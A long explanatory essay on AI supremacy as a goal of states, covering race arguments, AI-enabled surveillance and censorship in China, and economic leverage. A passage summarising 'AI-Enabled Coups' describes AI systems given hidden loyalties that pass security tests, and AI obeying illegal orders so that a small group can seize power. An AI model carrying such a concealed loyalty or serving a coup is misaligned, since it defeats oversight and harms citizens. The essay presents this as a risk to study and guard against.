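# AI Supremacy as a Goal of States: Repression, Economic Power, Military Advantage and the AI Arms Race

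## What AI supremacy means and why governments are expected to seek it

AI supremacy is a lead in artificial intelligence large and lasting enough to give a state enduring power over its rivals. Governments seldom use the phrase, and write instead of "dominance" or "leadership". The White House, for example, opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026).

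Governments want AI because it may help them control their own people, make their countries richer, and strengthen their armed forces. A government can want AI for these reasons without wanting to be first. Scholars of international relations distinguish absolute gains, which are worth having whatever a rival has, from relative gains, which exist only if a country has more than its rival. A new medicine is an absolute gain, while a missile defence that stops today's enemy missiles is a relative gain that disappears when the missiles improve. Much of the dispute about AI supremacy is about which kind of gain AI offers for each purpose, and so whether a government needs to be ahead of its rivals or only needs AI that is good enough.

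### Best models, widest use, control of inputs

Few policymakers have spelled out what the winner of an AI race would have won. Carchidi and Soliman (2024), in *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race to AI Supremacy*, complained that a full conception of supremacy "eludes policymakers", so American policy towards China tends to trail behind each innovation. They define supremacy as a state's having the greatest relative ability to manage the whole chain from basic research through commercial products and military uses to geopolitics. This definition reasonably covers what matters, but it offers no way to judge a state's overall position when it leads at one stage and lags at another.

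Writers use "supremacy" to mean three things. Some mean having the best models. On this view, the state whose companies build frontier AI, the usual name for the most capable general AI models at a given time, is winning. This view is tied to the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at most mental tasks, and then of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because of a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

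Others take AI supremacy to mean the widest use of AI across the economy and the armed forces. They see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which changes many industries and brings benefits through wide adoption. Kennedy (2026), in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, warns that the United States could build the most advanced systems in the world and still lose the global market. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* makes a similar argument about military power, that a three-month lead in models can disappear if the other side is faster at putting AI to use in operations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers also think mainly in terms of use, in testimony titled *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

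The last meaning of AI supremacy is control of inputs, above all the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI, known as compute. Anthropic, an American AI company with a commercial interest in the question, argued in May 2026 that China could catch up with or overtake the United States if Washington failed to close the loopholes in its chip controls. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* argues instead that neither side has a chokepoint through which it could deny AI to the other, because a competitor can combine weaker chips or work around their limits in software.

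A country can lead in one of these three senses and trail in another. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five separate contests between the United States and China. They judge that the United States may narrowly lead the race to AGI but is in a much weaker position in the other four. The three senses also differ in how much they depend on rivals. Control of inputs is relative, because a chip in one country's data centre cannot also be in another's. But a hospital that uses AI well benefits its country even if every foreign hospital does the same.

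In an arms race, two or more states quickly build up military power in response to one another. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with broad applications, not a weapon system. Parts of the competition may still qualify. AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military or police uses, and a foreign observer who sees a new data centre can't easily tell which of these it will serve.

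### Putin's remark and Bostrom's concept

The best-known statement of the idea is Vladimir Putin's. On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, he held an "open lesson" in the Yaroslavl region, which more than a million schoolchildren were due to watch online (Kremlin 2017, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future*). He told the students that AI brings colossal opportunities and threats that are hard to predict, and that the country that leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", in a translation from the Russian broadcaster RT (Meyer 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). He also warned against anyone gaining a "monopolist position" (Associated Press 2017, *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler...'*). Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition,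 and the Balance of Power*, credits Putin with bringing AI out of the laboratories to the forefront of international politics.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had given a more exact version three years earlier in *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the same definition. Bostrom argued that whether the leading AI project would gain such an advantage depended on how quickly AI went from roughly human level to superintelligence. If this took days or weeks, a project a few months ahead would finish before the runner-up had begun. If it took decades, others would have time to copy the leader and catch up. A project with a decisive strategic advantage might then form a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with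 a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

Readers doubted from the start that a lead in AI would bring domination. In an online reading group on this chapter (KatjaGrace, 2014, *Superintelligence 7*), Paul Christiano agreed that a very fast jump in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the rest of the world. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another participant offered the American atomic monopoly of 1945 as an example of a decisive advantage. Someone replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that a few atomic bombs would not have defeated it.

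Nuclear weapons remain the main obstacle to gaining a decisive military advantage through AI. Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give such an advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. AI that spread gradually through economies, as the machinery of the Industrial Revolution did, might not give its leading developer any such advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use a newer definition of decisive advantage, the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power indefinitely, and find it "not at all clear" that anyone could reach it. AI supremacy, as defined here, is a weaker condition, because a state could hold lasting power over its rivals without being able to impose its will on all of them.

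### The argument that capable governments will seek supremacy

Most predictions of a contest for supremacy rest on some form of the following argument.

1. No authority above states protects them, so each must look after its own security.
2. AI adds to a government's control at home, its wealth and its military force.
3. An early lead in AI may grow.
4. No government can rely on its rivals to hold back.

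Therefore any government with the means to compete for the lead will do so.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct a narrower version of the argument that concerns only AGI. It assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it brings a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that someone else is racing or soon will be. They add that a race needs a goal that ends it when reached, and that nobody speaks of a GDP race because no level of GDP would end it. The broader argument has a related gap, because a dangerous world and a useful technology give a government reason to want good AI, but not necessarily *better AI than anyone else*. For that, either a lead in AI must grow over time or AI must provide a kind of power that matters only by comparison, as military force largely does.

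The absence of a world government is the least disputed part of the argument, but scholars disagree about how states respond to it. Kenneth Waltz, who founded the neorealist school, held that it encourages moderate policies aimed at security. John Mearsheimer holds that great powers try to get as much power as they can, since only the strongest is safe. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states can cooperate through institutions even with no dominant power to enforce the rules. The premise would fail for any state that could count on an institution or an ally to protect it after it had fallen behind. Many smaller states are protected by another state, but the United States and China have no one to protect them. Even for them, the premise shows only that they need to keep themselves safe, and a nuclear deterrent that still works might do that without any lead in AI.

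AI will plausibly add to state power in some measure. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, the think tank RAND expects that applying AI to thousands of tasks in business, government and the military will raise productivity and eventually national power, though perhaps later than enthusiasts think. The premise would be false if the gains were small or if institutions could not absorb them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses sceptics who note that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything.

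The argument depends mostly on whether an early lead grows, which is far more contested. A lead could grow if AI does AI research. Better systems would speed up the work on their successors, which would speed it up further, until a small head start became a large one. Writers call the extreme case an intelligence explosion, and Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably already visible in the role that coding agents play in AI engineering. Analysts made a similar claim about economic and military advantages well before such agents existed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the view that whoever leads first gains compounding advantages that nobody can overcome, which it traces to a 2018 report from the Center for a New American Security.

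Arbel and Tokson think instead that a lead in AI would be hard to keep, because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and disclosed little about its methods. The release alone showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Rivals can also train their models on the outputs of better ones, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has documented campaigns in which three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Some leads in other technologies have lasted several decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, but Arbel and Tokson attribute those to factories, capital and tacit manufacturing skill. They think self-improving AI would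 give a durable lead only if its returns were exponential, which they doubt because hardware and electricity would soon limit progress.

The o1 episode is good evidence that methods don't stay secret for long. It is weaker evidence about what happens once AI does much of the research, because in 2024 people still did most of it. Being four months behind matters little if progress is steady, but it may matter a great deal if progress is accelerating. If followers stayed only a few months behind even when AI was doing much of the research, the premise would be false. A writer for the Lowy Institute expects roughly this outcome, arguing that unless the advantage is decisive at once, the United States would lose a monopoly on superintelligence just as it lost its monopoly on nuclear weapons.

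The security dilemma can make restraint between rivals difficult. The scholar John Herz coined the term in 1950 for a situation in which steps that one state takes to be safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The dilemma is worst when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI fits that description rather well. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count it the way they count planes or missiles. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts who treated the success of AlphaGo, the program Google's DeepMind built to play the board game Go, as a sign of American state power, although it was a private company's achievement.

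Patell and Guest describe two further problems with promises of restraint. A government that means no harm today may reason differently once AI has made it far stronger and it has little to lose by breaking its promise. The people who made the promise may also no longer be in power. The premise would nonetheless be false if states could reliably verify that others were keeping an agreement, or if they could remove the option of attacking. Patell and Guest also point out that reassurance need not be complete. A rival needs much less of it to stay calm if it doubts that decisive advantages are possible or expects them to be temporary. More simply, the premise would be false if the rival weren't trying to gain a decisive advantage first, which is how Rendall and colleagues think China looks at present.

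### What a contender needs

The conclusion applies only to governments with the means to compete, and few have them. A contender needs compute, the capital to buy it, the energy to run it, people who know how to build models, and data to train them on. In most of these the United States leads and China comes second, by the figures that Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, gives:

| | United States | China |
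| --- | --- | --- |
| Notable AI models, 2024 | 40 | 15 |
| Share of the world's AI computing-cluster performance, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |

Europe produced three notable models in the same year. Talent is more evenly spread than compute. China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. China is shortest on compute and capital, which Chan gives as one reason its industry works on efficient models and on adoption.

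Most money for AI comes from companies. American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The American lead that analysts describe is therefore largely the lead of a few firms, which the government can buy from and regulate but does not own. Segal considers the Chinese Communist Party's firmer control over Chinese companies an advantage for Beijing.

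Other states have the ambition and some of the means. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are investing in domestic AI industries, and by March 2024 Saudi Arabia was planning a $40 billion AI investment fund. Such governments often speak of AI sovereignty, meaning control over their own supply of AI, and *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that more will claim it as the technology improves. Full independence looks out of reach for nearly all of them. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, argues that no state outside the leading pair can secure every layer of the technology, however much it spends, and that these states can only choose between forms of managed dependency. Segal finds that the middle powers hope to gain an edge in one layer, such as chips or energy, and hope that using AI well will matter as much as inventing it. He warns that they may never catch up if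 AI comes to speed up its own development.

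## How AI helps governments control their own people

A government that wants to suppress opposition has to learn what people say and do, work out who they are, judge which of them are dangerous, act against those few, and keep everyone else from hearing about it. Each of these jobs used to take many people. AI can now do part of each, though it does some much better than others.

Much of the recent evidence concerns China and comes from *The party's AI* (2025), by Ryan, Allen and colleagues at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that advises the Australian government. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, funded the study. The researchers read procurement documents, police announcements, company filings and job advertisements, and tested Chinese AI models. They focused on areas where AI was spreading fast or where they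 saw growing risks to human rights, so the study does not describe Chinese AI as a whole. They also warn that officials and vendors have a motive to exaggerate, and that some of the policing and court systems may be partly propaganda.

### Finding people and acting against them

China publishes no full count of its surveillance cameras, but outside estimates put the number in the hundreds of millions. AI makes their footage more useful because it can review all of it. In the Pudong district of Shanghai, an operations centre known as the City Brain draws on at least 290,000 cameras, according to a 2021 press count, as well as emergency calls and visitor numbers in parks, among other sources. According to a 2023 procurement document, one township in the district wanted its own software to feed the centre, with algorithms that would spot illegally parked cars and also "monitor crowd gatherings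 in real time and trigger alarms", so a system bought for parking enforcement could also be used to detect protests.

Advances in computer vision made facial recognition reliable enough for practical use in the 2010s. In 2020 the newspaper of China's police ministry reported that Hangzhou's system had matched a man in the street with a known fugitive, and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Police also combine facial recognition with phone trackers and biometric databases. During the White Paper protests of late 2022, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to oppose covid lockdowns. Some protesters had covered their faces and never dealt with the police, but the authorities still traced them and warned them at home.

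A more ambitious use of AI is to predict who poses a risk. In Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform gives people risk scores based on camera footage, phone scans and informants' reports. In the CIVICUS interview *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), Fergus Ryan, lead author of the ASPI study, explained that these scores let police detain people for patterns of behaviour rather than for a specific crime. Early versions of the platform rated some people as high-risk by mistake, but police had orders to follow it anyway.

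A government with a ranked list of suspects can warn some people, arrest others and leave the great majority alone, which costs less and angers fewer people than a general crackdown. Chinese prosecutors and courts also use AI at this stage. Shanghai's 206 System, which the company iFlyTek developed and the city launched in 2019, pools data from police, prosecutors and courts, advises on arrests and estimates how dangerous a suspect is. Two academics with inside access found that it uses more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended, but did not fully disclose its data, models or accuracy.

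Shanghai's prosecutors have since trained large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help handle cases. According to an official description quoted by Ryan and colleagues, if the model recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to give reasons and send an approval form up the hierarchy. Some prisons use software that supposedly reads emotions. At one in Guangzhou, the software flagged inmates who seemed angry at roll-call, which prompted a visit from the prison psychologist. The researchers hesitate to call this a new kind of threat, because the Communist Party already controlled the police, the prosecutors and the courts, but they think AI makes an existing danger worse.

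The biggest change across these steps is in the cost of watching one more person. A human listener can follow one conversation at a time, so listening to twice as many people takes about twice as many listeners. With software, a state spends most of the money on cameras, databases and development before the watching starts, and each extra person then adds little more than the cost of some computing time. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes a dramatic fall in the money and labour needed for large-scale surveillance.

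AI may not reduce a government's total spending on domestic security, because the government may well use the savings to watch more people. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) finds it unclear whether AI has reduced this spending in China. A Taiwanese defence institute estimated China's spending at about 1.33 trillion yuan in 2019, more than the official military budget of 1.19 trillion.

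### Censorship and chatbots

In the early days of the Chinese internet, human reviewers did most of the censoring, usually after a post had appeared. With more than a billion people online by 2023, the big platforms turned to AI that scans text, images and video in real time. In September 2025, microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the prospect of living to 150. Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, gives the example of a WeChat user who joked about "immortality" in a private message to a colleague. The message appeared on the user's desktop app but vanished from the phone, and the colleague never received it.

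Chinese law holds platforms responsible for what their users post, so every platform needs a way to censor. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their tools to smaller companies, so the government does not have to develop most censorship software itself. Baidu's software estimates how likely each item is to break the rules, blocks the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to human reviewers, whose decisions become training data for the model. The companies that have to comply pay for the censorship, and competition between the sellers makes it cheaper and faster.

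Chinese companies also still employ human censors. Ryan and colleagues at ASPI reviewed more than 100 job postings for online censors from 2025. Employers asked for "political acumen" and a sense for news, because software still struggles with satire, new slang and changes in what the party forbids. The most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Censors also report the software's mistakes to its engineers, which helps automate their own jobs, and the researchers expect the need for them to shrink. The postings are good evidence that companies still want human censors, but they can't show whether each censor now covers much more material than before, which would be more useful to know.

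Governments can use chatbots to shape what people read without deleting anything. China's national standard for generative AI, in which "safety" includes political loyalty, sets numerical targets. Developers must leave out any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "undesirable". The finished model must decline at least 95% of questions on forbidden subjects, but should decline fewer than 5% of permitted questions on subjects such as history and culture. Without that second limit, developers could comply by making a model refuse to discuss anything remotely political.

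To test whether the same controls extend to images, the ASPI team assembled 200 pictures. Of these, 160 covered twelve topics likely to trigger censorship, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989 and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The other 40 were control images. The team asked four Chinese models to describe each image and explain its significance in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the same task for comparison. They ran each test three times. They also accessed two of the Chinese models through both Singapore-based and American hosting companies, to separate the filters a host adds from what the model learned in training.

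Alibaba's model Qwen responded to fewer than 30% of the sensitive prompts through Alibaba's own international cloud service, but through an American host it responded to 98% in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese and 65% in Traditional Chinese. Nearly all the refusals through the American host were written replies rather than error messages, which suggests that some of the censorship is in the model itself. On Alibaba's service, Qwen also failed to respond to 15% of the prompts in a control group, which were mainly about foreign protests such as Black Lives Matter demonstrations, so Alibaba's filter may treat protest of any kind as sensitive.

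Other models answered, but their answers depended on the language of the question. Baidu's Ernie mentioned the persecution of Falun Gong when asked in English about a photograph of the group protesting in London, but warned the user to resist "cults" when asked in Simplified Chinese.

The percentages do not show what a user in Beijing would see, because the team could not use servers in China, which require a Chinese phone number or a company account. The results for DeepSeek's model were inconclusive, since it was smaller and may not have recognised what the pictures meant. ChatGPT also declined to name the former president Hu Jintao, probably because of OpenAI's privacy rules, so not every omission is political. The strongest result is the comparison of one model on two hosts, because such differences between models cannot affect it.

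The Chinese state funds AI models in minority languages because China's roughly 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans are too few to make a good commercial model in either language worth the expense. In 2023 the education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University of China in Beijing that develops models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. One of its aims is to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would track topics and sentiment across text, pictures and video. Most of the evidence on these systems is about funding and stated aims, and Ryan and colleagues describe only some of the systems as having reached testing.

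### Soldiers and officials who might refuse

Surveillance and censorship do not always prevent mass protests. After the protests of 2022, Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people demonstrated across all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the regime had to use live ammunition and foreign militias to survive, and may have killed more than thirty thousand people.

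Every ruler has depended on soldiers, police officers and officials to carry out orders. If enough of them refuse, the ruler falls or has to back down. This dependence limits even dictators, who must keep their security forces paid and reasonably content. AI that could do the work of soldiers, police officers and officials would remove that limit.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways in which a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that obey no one else. Developers could give an AI system a secret loyalty to themselves that passes security tests and has no visible effect until the armed forces depend on the system. A few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons far better than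 anyone who might stop them.

They argue that this could happen in established democracies as well as dictatorships. A constitution depends on people to enforce it. If a president orders troops to stop parliament from meeting, officers and civil servants may refuse, and a president who expects them to refuse may never give the order. If AI systems did their jobs instead and followed the president's instructions even when they were illegal, the courts could still rule against the president, but there might be nobody left to enforce the ruling.

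Democracies already use some of the simpler tools of control. Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including licence-plate readers, facial-recognition vans and the Xinjiang platform. In both democracies and autocracies, they found many of the same features that make abuse possible, such as the use of administrative records for law enforcement, gaps in regulation, and staff who did not follow the procedures for human oversight. They had expected these features to differ a good deal. The sample is small and unusual, since it covers only six systems, all with enough public documentation in English. The comparison supports the view that elections alone do not prevent such features, but it is weak evidence of how likely a coup is.

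The coup argument depends on AI that can do most of the work of soldiers and officials, and no government in these studies is close to having it. China, for example, still needs people to recognise jokes about Xi. But partial replacement would matter too, because a ruler who needs only a tenth as many police officers can keep the most loyal tenth.

Rulers have reasons to hesitate before replacing an army with AI. They would depend on the few engineers who train and update it, and an AI secretly loyal to someone else would be as dangerous to a dictator as to a parliament. They might also reasonably doubt whether anyone could supervise systems that work faster than people can follow. These concerns may slow adoption, but they seem more likely to make rulers insist on AI from developers they control than to make them reject it.

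Davidson and colleagues propose remedies that would preserve some equivalent of people's ability to refuse orders. They want developers to build AI that will not help with a coup, outsiders to audit systems for secret loyalties, and governments to buy from several independent suppliers. A supplier's own rules can also limit what a government does with AI, which was one of the issues in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

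### Distorted data, false alarms and evasion

In 2018 the historian Yuval Harari argued that AI would turn the great weakness of twentieth-century dictatorships, their wish to concentrate all information in one place, into an advantage. Farrell (2023) disagrees in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*. He argues that as rulers get better at silencing dissent, they learn less about what people think, which they need to know to avoid being surprised by public anger. AI trained on what people say in public has the same problem, because its training data include only what people dare to say.

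Eddie Yang, a political scientist, calls this the authoritarian data problem and has tested it. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, and scored them with a Chinese social media company's model for detecting sensitive content. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that AI censorship became less accurate as repression rose, especially in political crises. Adding more censored posts to the training data hardly helped, but adding uncensored posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter helped significantly.

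Law is more skeptical of this remedy, because people on Weibo use coded language that Chinese speakers abroad don't. Law also cites simulations in which foreign data failed to make up for the bias. Both accounts could be right if foreign data make up for only part of the bias. The experiment is also a few years old, and newer language models trained on much more foreign text may do better.

A regime may not need very accurate information to survive. One reader replied to Farrell that the Communist Party has ruled China since 1949 with the help of reports from local officials and informants, and can probably go on doing so. A crisis is a harder test, because new slogans spread and old data are least useful. In 2022, for example, Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words for a filter to find.

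Even with honest data, finding dissidents among ordinary people is hard, because there are so few of them. Suppose that a share *p* of the population are real opponents, that a system catches a share *s* of them, and that it wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else. The proportion of flagged people who are real opponents is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Anastasopoulos and Lian consider a system that is 99% accurate and screens a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It flags about ten real threats and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a real threat. If officials make the system less sensitive, they punish fewer innocent people but miss more real threats. If they make it more sensitive, they miss fewer threats but punish more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that no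 amount of processing power can change the arithmetic.

If a system searching a million people for ten real threats wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, it would produce about ten false alarms, and the police could easily check everyone it flagged. Better AI could move closer to that accuracy, at least until it reached the limits of what people's behaviour reveals. False alarms are also a problem for a regime only if it cares about its mistakes. A list of 10,000 people, nearly all of them innocent, is a poor basis for a fair trial, but it is a hundred times shorter than a list of the whole population. In Xinjiang, where officers had to follow the policing platform despite its errors, the authorities seem to have accepted many wrongful detentions in order to miss fewer people.

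Officials can also undermine the system by misusing it. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. This kept people away for a while, but it showed the public that the codes were a political tool. Surveillance works largely because people believe someone may be watching, and Anastasopoulos and Lian think such episodes weaken that belief.

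Citizens try to evade surveillance and censorship. Hong Kong protesters used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and people on the mainland use coded language, virtual private networks (VPNs) and encrypted messaging apps. But Ryan calls the contest over coded language a "relentless game of Whac-a-Mole", since reviewers add each new phrase to the filters, and thinks individual precautions offer little protection in Xinjiang. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja et al., 2023) found that, on average, local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI reduced later unrest in China.

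The evidence is reasonably consistent if AI is good at finding people or things the state is already looking for, but bad at finding unknown opponents or recognising a new kind of protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian similarly distinguish identifying a known suspect from sifting a whole population. Finding known targets may matter more to a regime, however, because police who can quickly find everyone who attended one protest have a good chance of preventing the next.

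### Good enough AI from a trusted supplier

Governments can do most of this without leading other countries in AI, because they are using it on their own citizens. A better model in California does not make Hangzhou's cameras any worse at recognising faces. The technology behind those cameras was in wide commercial use before the AI boom of the 2020s. Several Chinese police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had added DeepSeek, a model that anyone can download, to their systems. Governments with no AI industry can buy surveillance equipment from China, the largest exporter. More advanced AI might not fix the most serious weakness, the authoritarian data problem. According to Yang's *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, better algorithms, more computing power and more data would not be enough to solve it.

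Being ahead does matter in the coup scenarios, where a group that wants to seize power needs better AI than the courts, army and opposition in its own country have. It could have that advantage even if the country lagged far behind the frontier.

Foreign AI worries such governments partly because their citizens may use it. Gemini gave the most open answers in ASPI's test, and people who can reach a model like that can ask about Tiananmen. A government can block foreign services, but many people will look for a way around the block if the domestic alternatives are much worse. Censors therefore need domestic chatbots close enough to the best foreign ones that people don't bother, and those chatbots must keep improving as foreign models do.

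A government that relies on a foreign company's AI also has to worry that the company could cut off service, pass on data or leave a backdoor. Baidu sells a version of its censorship software that runs entirely on a customer's own servers, which suits state-linked clients under China's data rules. In September 2025 the Tibetan branch of China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, sought a contractor to move a Tibetan-language model onto Huawei's chips. These are reasons for a country to control its own AI, which it can do without leading the world in AI. The reasons grow stronger the more a ruler relies on AI in place of people, because a ruler whose police force ran on foreign software would have to trust a foreign company more than most rulers have trusted their generals.

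## How AI promises economic power

AI could make a country economically powerful by raising productivity, speeding up research, and bringing in revenue from sales of models and chips. The country's government also gains some power over other countries that rely on its companies' AI.

### Productivity, research, sales and leverage

Economists trace a country's output to its labour, its capital, and how efficiently it combines them. They call this efficiency total factor productivity. Rich countries already have plenty of capital, so most of their growth comes from efficiency. AI raises efficiency when it helps a programmer or a lawyer do more work in a day.

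Nobody knows how large the effect will be. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, collects forecasts of how much AI will add to GDP within about ten years. They include 0.9% to 1.6% for the United States from the economist Daron Acemoglu, 7% for the world from Goldman Sachs, and 20% to 45% for the United States from a Bank for International Settlements paper. The information technology revolution raised American GDP by about 14%, according to one estimate. All these forecasts assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. The economist Robin Hanson calculated in 2001 that the economy would grow by 45% a year if machines could do every human task.

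The White House economists argue that the lowest forecasts already look wrong, because AI investment alone raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This argument is weak because the forecasts concern what AI will add to output after a decade, whereas a new data centre counts towards GDP in the year a company builds it, even if it never earns back its cost.

Faster research could matter more than faster office work, because a discovery keeps producing benefits. The best-known example of AI speeding up research is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures and helped its developers win a Nobel Prize in 2024. But DeepMind published its predictions, so drug companies in any country can use them.

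Sales of AI models are still small beside a national economy. Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. That is less than 0.2% of American output. Chip sales bring in money even from rivals, since Chinese developers have trained almost all their models on American hardware. How much of a model's value the seller keeps depends on competition. A company with the only good model could charge foreign customers nearly everything it was worth to them, but if several companies had similar models, competition would lower the price and customers would keep most of the benefit.

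The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe the use of economic ties for coercion as "weaponized interdependence". Global networks for finance, data and trade run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can gather information from the traffic that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can limit or cut off other countries' access, which they call the chokepoint effect. A large cloud provider gives its home government both opportunities. Companies can also use a hub for their own purposes, and Segal warns that AI firms could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content moderation.

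AI has many chokepoints, and no country controls all of them. *AI's Economic Winners*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, lists several. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes the vast majority of those chips, Japan produces roughly 90% of two groups of chemicals that the factories need, and China dominates rare earth mining and processing. China has used its position to pressure Washington. Farrell, in *The Weaponized World Economy*, sees the American "framework deal" with China in June 2025 as the moment when the United States began to learn what it is like to have its own methods used against it.

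A chokepoint gives power only while the target has no good substitute. Chipmaking machines are therefore a strong chokepoint, because a rival might need many years to copy them, but AI models are a weak one. RAND researchers, whose findings CFR summarises, counted visits to the main American and Chinese chatbots from 135 countries. In the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the Chinese share rose by ten percentage points, to 13%. By August it had fallen back to around 6%, and American models had 93%. American companies dominated, but many users had been willing to try an alternative almost immediately.

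### How a lead could grow

Training a model is mostly a fixed cost. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $490 million to train, and would have cost the same whether it had a thousand users or a hundred million. A company with more customers therefore has a lower training cost per customer. It can spend the extra revenue on chips, train a better model and win more customers. If AI also does much of the research, each model speeds up the development of the next. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, which he called a reluctant view.

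Small differences in growth compound. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. AI raises the leader's growth to 4% a year, while the follower's stays at 2%. After *t* years the leader's economy is (1.04/1.02)ᵗ times as large as the follower's. Now suppose that after ten years the follower starts to adopt the leader's methods and grows at 5%, because copying is easier than inventing.

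| Year | Leader (4%) | Follower that never copies (2%) | Follower that copies from year 10 (5%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 148 | 122 | 122 |
| 20 | 219 | 149 | 199 |
| 30 | 324 | 181 | 323 |

After 30 years, the leader is 79% richer if the follower doesn't copy it, but only slightly richer if the follower does. Even with copying, the follower needs twenty years to nearly close the gap that opened in the first ten. If it had only matched the leader's 4% growth, the gap would have stayed at 21% permanently.

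Growth might not stay steady, however. If AI can do people's work, a country can spend its output on more AI workers, who produce more output, which buys more workers. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) represents this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is the size of the economy at the start and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so the larger economy always grows faster. Take a leader twice the follower's size, growing at 4% against the follower's 2%. After 20 years it is six times as large, and after 24 years 26 times. In year 25 the equation gives infinite output, so nobody should take the last few years literally, but the gap widens long before that.

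Faster growth also means that the same delay leaves a country further behind. The funder Coefficient Giving compares this to cyclists riding downhill, who stay the same time apart but get further apart in distance as they speed up. A country two years ahead of its rival is 4% richer if both economies grow at 2% a year, but 69% richer if both grow at 30%.

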